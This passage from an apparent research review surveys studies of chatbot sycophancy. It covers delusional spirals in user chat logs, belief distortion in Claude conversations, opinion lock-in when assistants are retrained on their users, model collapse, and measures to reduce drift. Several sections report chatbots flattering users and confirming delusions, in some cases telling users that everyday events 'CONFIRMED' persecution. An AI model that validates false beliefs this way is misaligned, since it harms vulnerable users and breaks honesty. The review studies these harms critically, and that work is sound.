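*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. The participants had volunteered through the Human Line Project or a survey about harm from chatbots, and journalists had referred some of them. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so everyone in the sample had such signs. Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

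A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 78% of the time in a test sample. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussion of whether the AI was sentient.

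The figure for sycophancy may be misleading because it includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said. More strikingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, but this is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If chatbots are just as flattering to people who never become deluded, flattery alone cannot explain why others do.

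Mehta and colleagues used the same people's logs to study who was influencing whom. They compared a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The second model represents the possibility that the delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote, just as people once had delusions about radio and television. The first model predicted the messages much better.

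They also estimated how much earlier delusional messages raised the odds of further ones. The figures are averages over whole conversations, converted here from logarithms:

| Influence | Typical increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones | 3.0 times |
| User's earlier messages on her later ones | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 1.5 times |
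| User's messages on the chatbot's | 1.3 times |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. After that, the chatbot's own earlier messages kept the delusion going. A mirroring weight does not capture this influence of the chatbot's messages on its later replies. An assistant may agree with a user once and then stay consistent with its own words, even if she does not repeat her view. Starting a new conversation would remove those words from the context unless a memory system brought them back.

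Better prediction does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. If a chatbot responds to early hints in what a user writes, its messages will predict her later ones even if they don't influence her. The labels are also unreliable in places, since human raters agreed with the language model on only about two thirds of the user messages it had marked as delusional. An experiment could give clearer evidence, but Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

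### How often conversations distort beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) began with ordinary use instead of known cases. It used a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

The researchers distinguished the potential for distortion from signs that it had occurred. The potential was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. Signs of actual distortion included the user acting on a false belief.

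| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

The second row is not a subset of the first, since the researchers also looked for actual distortion in conversations with only moderate potential.

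Sycophantic validation was the most common source of potential distortion, ahead of made-up information. In some conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that everyday events proved people were persecuting them. Users typically sought out this validation and built on it. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This resembles the loop in the Bayesian models, except that the users were often asking for agreement.

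These are percentages of conversations, so they don't show what share of users were affected. The second row corresponds to about 720 conversations in the sample, which could have come from 720 people or from a few dozen who used Claude constantly. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they could not follow a belief from one session to the next.

The true rate of distortion could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues consider their figure a likely lower bound, because a user who acts on a false belief may never return to mention it. But because the outcome is so rare, even occasional mistakes by the classifier can add many false cases. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time on a four-level scale, so it could still confuse moderate and severe cases.

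The rate also varied widely by topic. Claude's potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate. A service that people used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate with the same model.

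### Is amplified belief the right description?

Reporters and some researchers call these cases "AI psychosis". In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that the term groups together conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to separate. One published definition covers any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under that definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who started sleeping badly after heavy AI use would have AI psychosis, even if they had no trouble telling what is real.

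They also object to defining a condition by what a delusion is about. A person who believes her neighbours are spying on her may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these can require different treatment. A delusion about a chatbot may likewise occur in several disorders. Messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions long predate chatbots.

Nielsen and Osler mainly object to the focus on false beliefs. They argue that psychosis involves a wider change in how a person experiences the world, including a loss of the sense of sharing it with other people. A sycophantic chatbot could contribute by seeming to be another person who sees things as the user does. The user may then feel that they still live in a shared reality while their world becomes increasingly private. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift", and they think it can happen without psychosis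 or any delusional belief.

If they are right, a model that tracks only a user's confidence in one false claim misses much of what goes wrong. Correcting the claim might also do little good, since the chatbot would still be the main companion the user relies on to make sense of things. Their account is philosophical, and they do not test it against data. In the 19 logs, every user treated the chatbot as a person and expressed a bond with it, which fits their account. But the logs also contain constant validation of particular beliefs, so they do not favour one account over the other.

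### Who has the long conversations?

Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that serious cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems. They typically involve hours of use at a time, often at the expense of sleep, food and human company. Losing any of these could harm someone's mental health whatever the chatbot wrote. The illness may also cause the heavy use, because people who are becoming unwell may seek out long conversations.

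A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1% of a million users are vulnerable and have a 1% risk of a delusional episode, everyone else has a 0.01% risk, and chatbots don't affect either risk. If half of the vulnerable users and 5% of the others have very long conversations, people who have long conversations will have episodes at nearly seven times the rate of people who don't (0.10% compared with 0.015%).

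The same problem affects Moore and colleagues' finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have written more of them and also stayed longer. Moore and colleagues accept both explanations.

Some cases suggest that not everyone affected was already heading for a breakdown. The Pulitzer Center describes a man called Jim who had never experienced psychosis or mania before he became severely unwell while talking to the chatbot Grok. He did have post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of addiction, so he may still have been at higher risk than most. Of nine people interviewed who had been through delusional spirals, more than half had first come to chatbots for practical work, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About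 How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*. This suggests that they were not seeking confirmation of a delusion, although it cannot show what would have happened to them without a chatbot.

In the Claude conversations, signs of distortion were also more common among users who seemed more vulnerable, even when the researchers considered only conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. Agreement that has little effect on most people may affect someone in a crisis much more, and experiments on the general population would largely miss this because they include few such people.

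## What happens when the assistant is retrained on its users

Retraining links one user's beliefs to other people's. If many users reward an answer saying that films are getting longer, the next version of the assistant will be more likely to give it to people who had no view on the subject. Some of them will believe it and reward similar answers, and the version after that will learn from their reactions.

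The assistant's prior was fixed in the models of conversation described so far. Retraining could move it towards the views of most users, towards whatever raters like, or hardly at all if the original training data keep their influence.

### When confidence echoes

Qiu and colleagues model the slow loop as a group of people estimating an unknown number, such as the average length of new films. In each round, each person makes a noisy measurement and hears the assistant's current estimate. The assistant forms its estimate from what all its users believe. Each estimate has a precision, which works like a count of the observations behind it.

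Trust discounts that count. If a user's trust in the assistant is 0.1, the user treats an estimate reported as resting on 1,000 observations as if it rested on 100. Qiu and colleagues write $\lambda_2$ for each user's trust in the assistant and $\lambda_1$ for the assistant's trust in each user. $\lambda_1$ represents the strength of preference learning.

Double counting causes the problem, as it did for the jurors who could read each other's votes. When the assistant is retrained on a user's extra confidence, its next estimate reflects that confidence, and she counts it as new evidence.

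Suppose there are $N-1$ users and one assistant, and each user gains one observation's worth of confidence. The assistant gains $(N-1)\lambda_1$, and each user then gets back $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the echo dies away. If it is above 1, each echo is larger than the last. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

separates two outcomes. At or below it, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. Above it, the probability of reaching the truth is zero.

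With 100 users and one assistant, trust of 0.1 in each direction gives $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, which is exactly the threshold. The table shows how many observations each user's confidence is worth at this level of trust and slightly below and above it. We calculated these values from Qiu and colleagues' equations, assuming the assistant makes no measurements of its own.

| Trust in each direction | Size of each echo | Confidence after 100 rounds | Confidence after 200 rounds |
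|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.90 | 840 | 1,860 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2,550 | 10,100 |
| 0.105 | 1.10 | 26,000 | 3.6 million |
| *Observations the 100 users really made* | | *10,000* | *20,000* |

Just below the threshold, users are less confident than the group's evidence justifies. At the threshold, their confidence exceeds what the evidence justifies after about 400 rounds, although their estimates still approach the truth. Just above it, confidence grows exponentially while measurements arrive at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have no effect. This is *lock-in*, where a population is so confident in a belief that new evidence no longer changes it.

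The theorem is less informative about how wrong the group will be, because "false" here means only "not exactly right." With trust of 0.105, the locked-in estimate reflects about as much information as 4,100 independent observations, so it typically misses the truth by less than 2% of the error in a single measurement. The error is this small because the users' errors are independent and mostly cancel out. Real people often share a mistake, for example because the same two long films were in the news, and lock-in would then preserve that mistake after better evidence arrived.

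### What the threshold assumes

The basic result treats trust as constant. Qiu and colleagues extend it to trust that differs between users and changes slowly, provided the total strength of the loop always stays above some value greater than 1. This excludes users who stop trusting an assistant once it has misled them. The result also assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting. If users and the assistant could each subtract what they had previously told the other, the double counting would disappear.

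The threshold for lock-in depends heavily on the number of users. With a billion users and constant trust, it would be only about 0.00003 in each direction, so practically any trust would cause lock-in. But this assumes that the assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and the product would be $\lambda_2$ for any number of users. Lock-in would then require people to trust the assistant's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows, and note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Nobody has measured how $\lambda_1$ changes with the number of users when real assistants are trained, so we don't know which side of the threshold they are on.

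### Simulated groups and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also tested the loop in ordinary language, in the simulation described earlier. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and their authority, and every group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Opinions about Ginsburg were initially split two ways, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

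The instructions probably contributed to these extreme end points. They told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. They also told the authority to choose one of the group's existing beliefs, which discouraged compromises that nobody already held.

In one exchange, a simulated person said that Ginsburg had lost her legacy because of her pride, and the authority answered that her decision reflected resilience and dedication. Three of the five group beliefs it had just seen also defended her, so the answer could have come from the majority or from GPT-4.1-Nano's own leaning.

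Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree of related subjects, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

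On this measure, the diversity of messages to GPT-4 fell over the year, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts. The diversity of messages to GPT-3.5 rose, although it fell when the analysis included all subjects. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some specialised tasks from one model to the other, but point out that this would not explain the difference on moral and political subjects.

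The site switched to a new model version on three dates, and the trend in diversity turned downward after each switch. Many other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden change at the time of a switch is some evidence that the new version caused it. But a new version may also be better at certain tasks and attract different requests.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, language and the passage of time. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure ($p = 0.07$). Those two measures treat related subjects as entirely separate, and Qiu and colleagues consider them less informative.

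Two larger problems remain. First, the hypothesis requires each new version to have learned from people like those in the data. Qiu and colleagues concede that OpenAI may not have trained on this site's conversations. They assume the site's users resemble ChatGPT users in general, but they do not establish how much these versions learned from any users' conversations. Second, the analysis measures which subjects people raised, not what they believed, so two people who both ask about abortion count as similar even if they disagree completely. We think the results justify a better study but are weak evidence that a belief loop was operating.

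### Training on text that models wrote

Users also affect later models by publishing text that an assistant wrote for them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on such text causes irreversible defects, a process known as model collapse. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output. Rare words and ideas are sometimes missing from that sample, so the next model can't learn them. Chance also drove the coin-toss chains to all heads or all tails when models merely copied the proportions they saw.

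That early result came from an unusually harsh procedure, in which model-written text replaced the original human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if developers add the model-written text to the human data instead. Each generation then trains on the original data again, much as cinema listings kept accurate information circulating among the chain of film-goers. It is unsettled how much human text this requires, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) points to evidence that a small, fixed share is not enough.

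Model-written text doesn't always cause collapse, either. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that in a simple model, total collapse takes so many generations that it is practically no threat at present. Rare material could still disappear much earlier.

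In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) explain which material disappears by treating collapse as iterated learning. They trained two language models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and learned from the previous generation's text. This is close to the chain of learners with a shared prior in Griffiths and Kalish's proof.

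Rare forms disappeared first. In LLaMA-2's output, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verb forms fell by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than basic sentence patterns.

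Guo and colleagues also measured how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. They began one set of chains with ordinary text, which scored 0.41, and another with artificially regular text, which scored 0.52. Both scores rose for about three generations, then fell to 0.31 and 0.33. By then the starting text made little difference, as the theorem predicts, and the base model's tendencies dominated.

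Filtering changed the outcome only when the filter selected for something relevant. Keeping a random 70% of passages made no difference. When Guo and colleagues kept the 70% that best conveyed information, according to a separate model, the score after ten generations was 0.48. User ratings are also a filter, but they select for what people like.

### Training on the answers people choose

Preference training can turn raters' modest preference for agreement into a strong tendency for the assistant to agree, either in one heavy round, as in the earlier example, or over many light ones.

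As an example of our own, suppose 10% of a model's answers to some question flatter the user, and each generation of retraining multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5, as one unit of training pressure did in the earlier example. After ten generations, 86% of answers are flattering, and the share keeps rising toward 100%. The next table shows what happens if each generation also trains on some of the original data, in which 10% of answers are flattering.

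| Original data in each generation | Flattering answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 10% |

The model's starting prior largely determines the result if retraining includes enough of the original human data, but affects only how long the process takes if it includes none. Keeping these data therefore limits how far raters can move the model, as well as preserving the quality of its text.

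People's tastes may change as they use the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the loop by letting users' preferences drift towards the model's average output. They prove that when a model trains only on the outputs users pick, any kind of output with a large enough early advantage takes over completely, and users' preferences end up matching it. When the training data also includes enough original data, there is only one possible end point, whatever users liked at the start.

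The experiments used an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially liked only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds of retraining. When they initially liked only cats, cat pictures dominated instead. When 90% of the retraining data was original, all ten categories stayed close to equal in both cases. When 50% was original, the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks each fell from 10% to between 6% and 8%.

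These runs show that early advantages can become permanent, but they provide little evidence about changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and changing that rate mainly affected how fast they drifted. With the settings Wei and colleagues used, the proof guarantees a single end point only if user-picked outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, although 10% caused no problem in the experiments.

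Companies also choose which answers a model learns from. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner filters its outputs before the public does, and the process repeats indefinitely. If both sides share some favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, the survivors are the owner's favourites that the public likes most. For example, if a company wanted only cautious answers and users wanted only flattering ones, the model would end up giving the most flattering of the cautious answers.

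In this account, the base model's prior determines the mix among outputs that both filters rate equally and has no lasting influence on anything else. But Falahati and colleagues assume that the original data become a negligible share of the training set, the condition under which raters always win.

They also prove that no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point. Companies that keep retraining in this way therefore have to give up some variety, fairness or independence from the starting point.

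### One model for people who disagree

So far we have treated "the public" as having a single set of preferences. When users disagree, the majority is not certain to win, because a model that learns from everyone can give a minority unusual influence.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study this for writing style. Each writer $i$ has a preferred style $r_i$ and a tendency to conform $\lambda_i$, which is the weight she gives the model's style over her own. If the model never changes, writers settle between their preferred styles and the model's. If the model keeps learning from their writing, its own style settles at

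$$q^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)},$$

where $w_i$ is writer $i$'s share of the training data. The model's original style does not appear in the formula. Its influence fades because each update keeps only part of the previous version and nothing brings the original back.

Writers who conform less have more influence on the model. Suppose 90% of writers prefer a style at 0 on some scale and conform strongly ($\lambda = 0.8$), while 10% prefer a style at 1 and conform weakly ($\lambda = 0.2$). The model settles at 0.31, so the 10% who conform weakly account for nearly a third of its style. Stubborn jurors had a similar advantage in Navarro and colleagues' example. The same formula might apply to opinions, but Thejaswi and colleagues did not test it on opinions or on real writers.

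In this model, if everyone conforms equally, the distances between writers' styles shrink by the same proportion whether the shared assistant is fixed or retrained. Retraining only changes which style they move towards. Personalised assistants leave people further apart, but may not protect each person's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

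*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions that favour the majority. People in its model learn from one another and from an AI system that trains on everyone's beliefs. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and everyone starts with equally good information. The majority's information should have a weight of 67% in the group's final belief. If people are five times as likely to be connected to members of their own group, that weight rises to 76% even without AI, because minority views spread less easily. Complete segregation would push it towards 80%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority's beliefs get more than 80% of the weight in the AI's training, the AI makes the group's final belief less accurate at any level of segregation.

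Giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and can distort beliefs again when they hardly mix. Frequent retraining makes good weights harder to find. If the AI updates too quickly, essentially no fixed set of weights improves accuracy across a wide range of plausible social networks and patterns of AI use. A slower system relies more on its past outputs, so it feeds recent distortions back less strongly.

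The AI in this analysis starts with no information and no prior of its own, like the assistant in Qiu and colleagues' equations. Actual assistants get a prior from extensive training on human text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity of models' outputs to their base models, which suggests that later training does not erase all of the base models' tendencies. How much of the prior survives many rounds of retraining should depend on whether developers build each version from the last or return to the same base model and human data. Guo and colleagues returned to the same base model.

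### Are people becoming more alike?

The best recent evidence of convergence concerns language. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. Submissions to the same contest have become more alike in their literal wording, but he found no evidence that the contestants' approaches have.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) examines the uptake of words associated with AI in news writing. These words can spread because journalists use assistants to write, because they pick up the vocabulary themselves, or both. Only picking up the vocabulary would be a change in the journalists themselves, and neither explanation would show that their opinions had changed.

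Wording and opinion may be harder to separate when an assistant edits an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that text reworked by language models differs in vocabulary, emotion and the conclusions it argues for. A company that trained on such text as a record of what people think would be training partly on a model's conclusions. The writers might also adopt those conclusions, as some people adopted the views of Jakesch and colleagues' opinionated assistant after writing with it.

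Even the claim that models give everyone similar ideas is disputed. A 2025 study argued that models are converging on an "Artificial Hivemind". In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study never gave people the same task. People might rely on a few familiar metaphors too, so the clusters alone do not show that models are less varied than the people who use them.

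None of these studies measured whether people's opinions are converging. Burtch's results are a good reason not to infer this from people's language, since his contestants came to write more alike but kept solving problems in different ways.

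## Ways to reduce drift

Developers can change how an assistant answers, what it remembers, what its users know about it, and which data train the next version. Most tests of these changes check only whether the assistant agrees with users less. The few that also track people's opinions and confidence show that making the assistant less agreeable, or users less trusting, does not guarantee less drift.

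### Telling the assistant not to agree

The easiest measure is to add an instruction to the system prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested instructing the model to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree".

Having the model also re-examine its own answers may not help. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models accepted false medical claims in 7% of conversations with several turns, nearly three times the rate for single questions. In those conversations, they accepted fewer than 2% of the claims when they devoted little of their reasoning to re-examining their own answers, and about 77% when they devoted more than 40% of it to doing so. This does not prove that re-examining answers causes agreement, because models may do it more when they are already unsure.

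Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also backfire. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates. The instruction made Llama agree with the user more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree more. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split when models judged disputes in which one party was the user. The same kind of instruction made GPT-4.1 side against the user, while a small Qwen model still sided overwhelmingly with the user.

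An assistant that over-corrects in effect has a negative mirroring weight. Suppose the film-goer says 60% of new films run more than two hours, and the assistant's prior is 30%. At a weight of −0.2, its answer is $-0.2 \times 60 + 1.2 \times 30 = 24\%$. Her opinion still affects the answer, so someone with the opposite opinion would get a different one.

Another possible drawback is lost information. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, an instruction against sycophancy reduced shifts from a right answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without a reasoning step, about a fifth of their correct answers turned into expressions of uncertainty.

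People may also dislike the result. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and a default with no such instructions. Under repeated pressure to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

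Two hundred people then discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. They changed their opinions at a similar rate with every version, but the accuracy-first version was more likely than the default to lower their confidence. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how often opinions changed. A company that used these ratings for retraining would be rewarding the less accurate versions.

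### Changing what training rewards

An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so its tendency to agree returns when the instruction is missing. Training can change the tendency itself. In the earlier example of preference training, agreeing answers scored 0.41 higher than correcting ones. Subtracting 0.41 from the score of every agreeing answer would cancel that advantage, so training would not change the rate of agreement.

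Because users are often right, a flat penalty on agreement would also teach the model to resist valid corrections. Shapira and colleagues' experiment with zeroed weights had this side effect.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction. It applies this standard to three datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 36% of comparisons and less agreeable in 25%. This gap of about 11 points was similar in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

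The collections differed more when users made false claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Companies might therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing different raters or by giving more weight to examples where the user needs correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend both but did not train a model on rebalanced data to see how much it would help.

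Companies also use AI models as raters, and their instructions can accidentally reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for "social harmony", the criteria favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with criteria for 20 such values, and other copies with criteria for the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral rater.

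Better criteria would thus have removed only a few percentage points of inappropriate agreement here, even though the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause such agreement. But the gap was still widening when training stopped, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

### Choosing evidence without regard to the user's guess

A more direct remedy is to stop the user's hypothesis from influencing which evidence she sees. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, random sequences worked best. They worked better even than sequences chosen to contradict the person's guess, since those sequences still depended on the guess.

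The film-goer's assistant could draw a random sample of releases from a film database and report all their running times. This would limit the influence of both her prior and the assistant's. Requiring the assistant to tell the truth is a weaker safeguard, because Chandra and colleagues found in simulation that a truthful bot can still mislead by selecting facts that suit the user's view.

Few questions come with a complete list of evidence to sample from. The researchers knew the rule and could prepare valid sequences in advance, but an assistant discussing immigration must decide which studies are relevant, and its own prior will affect that choice. Random evidence can also be less useful to someone with a specific problem, such as a patient with an unusual illness who needs studies of that illness.

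### Removing the user's view from the context

An assistant can turn a user's statement into a neutral question and answer that instead. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements with varying degrees of conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much more sycophantic in response to the statements than to the questions, especially when the statements began "I am convinced". In Botas and colleagues' scores, assistants also mirrored users less when users asked questions than when they gave instructions.

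The researchers then had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering, and compared this with instructing it not to be sycophantic. On the log-odds scale of their statistical model, rewriting reduced sycophancy 1.6 times as much as the instruction did when one model did both steps, and 2.7 times as much when one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to another. The second arrangement probably works better because the answering model never receives the user's opinion.

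Users can do the same by asking "How have film lengths changed?" instead of saying that films are getting longer. But the experiment covered only single exchanges with synthetic prompts, and Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could alter what a user meant or make an answer less comforting. Rewriting could also discard evidence. If a patient says she is convinced that a drug causes her headaches because they stop whenever she stops taking it, the answer should take that pattern into account.

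Stored memory can bring a belief back even when the user asks a neutral question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user and then a message from that user designed to invite agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

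The profile had less influence when it was further from the message. When a long series of unrelated maths, science and coding questions separated the two, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with neither the profile nor the questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants might leave out or rewrite profiles when a task calls for factual correction.

Switching memory off reduces sycophancy but doesn't eliminate it. *PersistBench* (2026) tried this with five models and found a substantial reduction, but about 30% of answers still failed its test. That figure may be too high, because the AI judge was given the stored beliefs even when the model was not, and may have counted chance agreement as sycophancy.

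Starting a fresh session removes the assistant's earlier words, which seemed to prolong delusions in the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied. But the user still remembers her conclusions and may repeat them in her first message. Fresh sessions and memory limits also discard useful facts, such as an allergy, and any earlier pushback that might have made the assistant less sycophantic.

A more selective system would decide how to use each memory. *MemSyco-Bench* distinguishes between memories that serve as evidence, background or a guide to personal taste, and those that are outdated or best ignored. The assistant should use a note that the film-goer likes short films on weeknights when it recommends films, but a note that she thinks films are getting longer should not affect what it tells her about film lengths.

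### Warning users

Warnings can help people resist deliberate persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that language models can have motives to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue.

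Without the notice, people's views moved 8.4 points out of 100 towards the model's side. The notice cut this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue, in addition to giving them the notice, made no significant difference. The notice did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The model argued against anyone with a clear initial view, so some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, which occurs whenever researchers measure opinions twice and which a warning would not prevent.

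Warnings seem less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another version of the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

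Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw a banner felt about as much in the right as those who saw none, and were about as willing to repair the relationship. The banners reduced how much people felt in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.2, so the banners could have had a modest benefit that the experiment didn't detect.

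The experiments differed in subject, wording and timing, so we can't be sure why one warning worked better. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better because their model mostly argued against people's views, and the warning gave people a reason to keep what they already believed. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot told people what they probably wanted to hear. If this explanation is right, general warnings about AI could protect users from unwanted persuasion but also make them dismiss useful disagreement. An experiment could test this by giving the same warning to users of two versions of one assistant, one that agrees with them and one that disagrees.

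The forewarned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations resisted false certainty much better, but they knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chose its reports. Real users often fail to recognise sycophancy. Most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) could not describe a difference between a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and many who noticed a difference attributed it to their own prompts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, 7% of people who talked to the affirming chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their comments, almost the same as the 8% for the other version.

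Some users develop ways to detect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described submitting deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, and comparing the answers with other models or books. Some then asked the assistant to adopt a more critical persona. These methods are sensible, but people who never noticed the problem would not have posted about it, and the analysis did not test whether the methods kept anyone's beliefs more accurate.

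Noshin and colleagues also found that some people wanted affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. They argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. An assistant can comfort someone without confirming a false belief, but people in distress may not always experience comfort and confirmation as separate.

### Keeping the loop out of the training data

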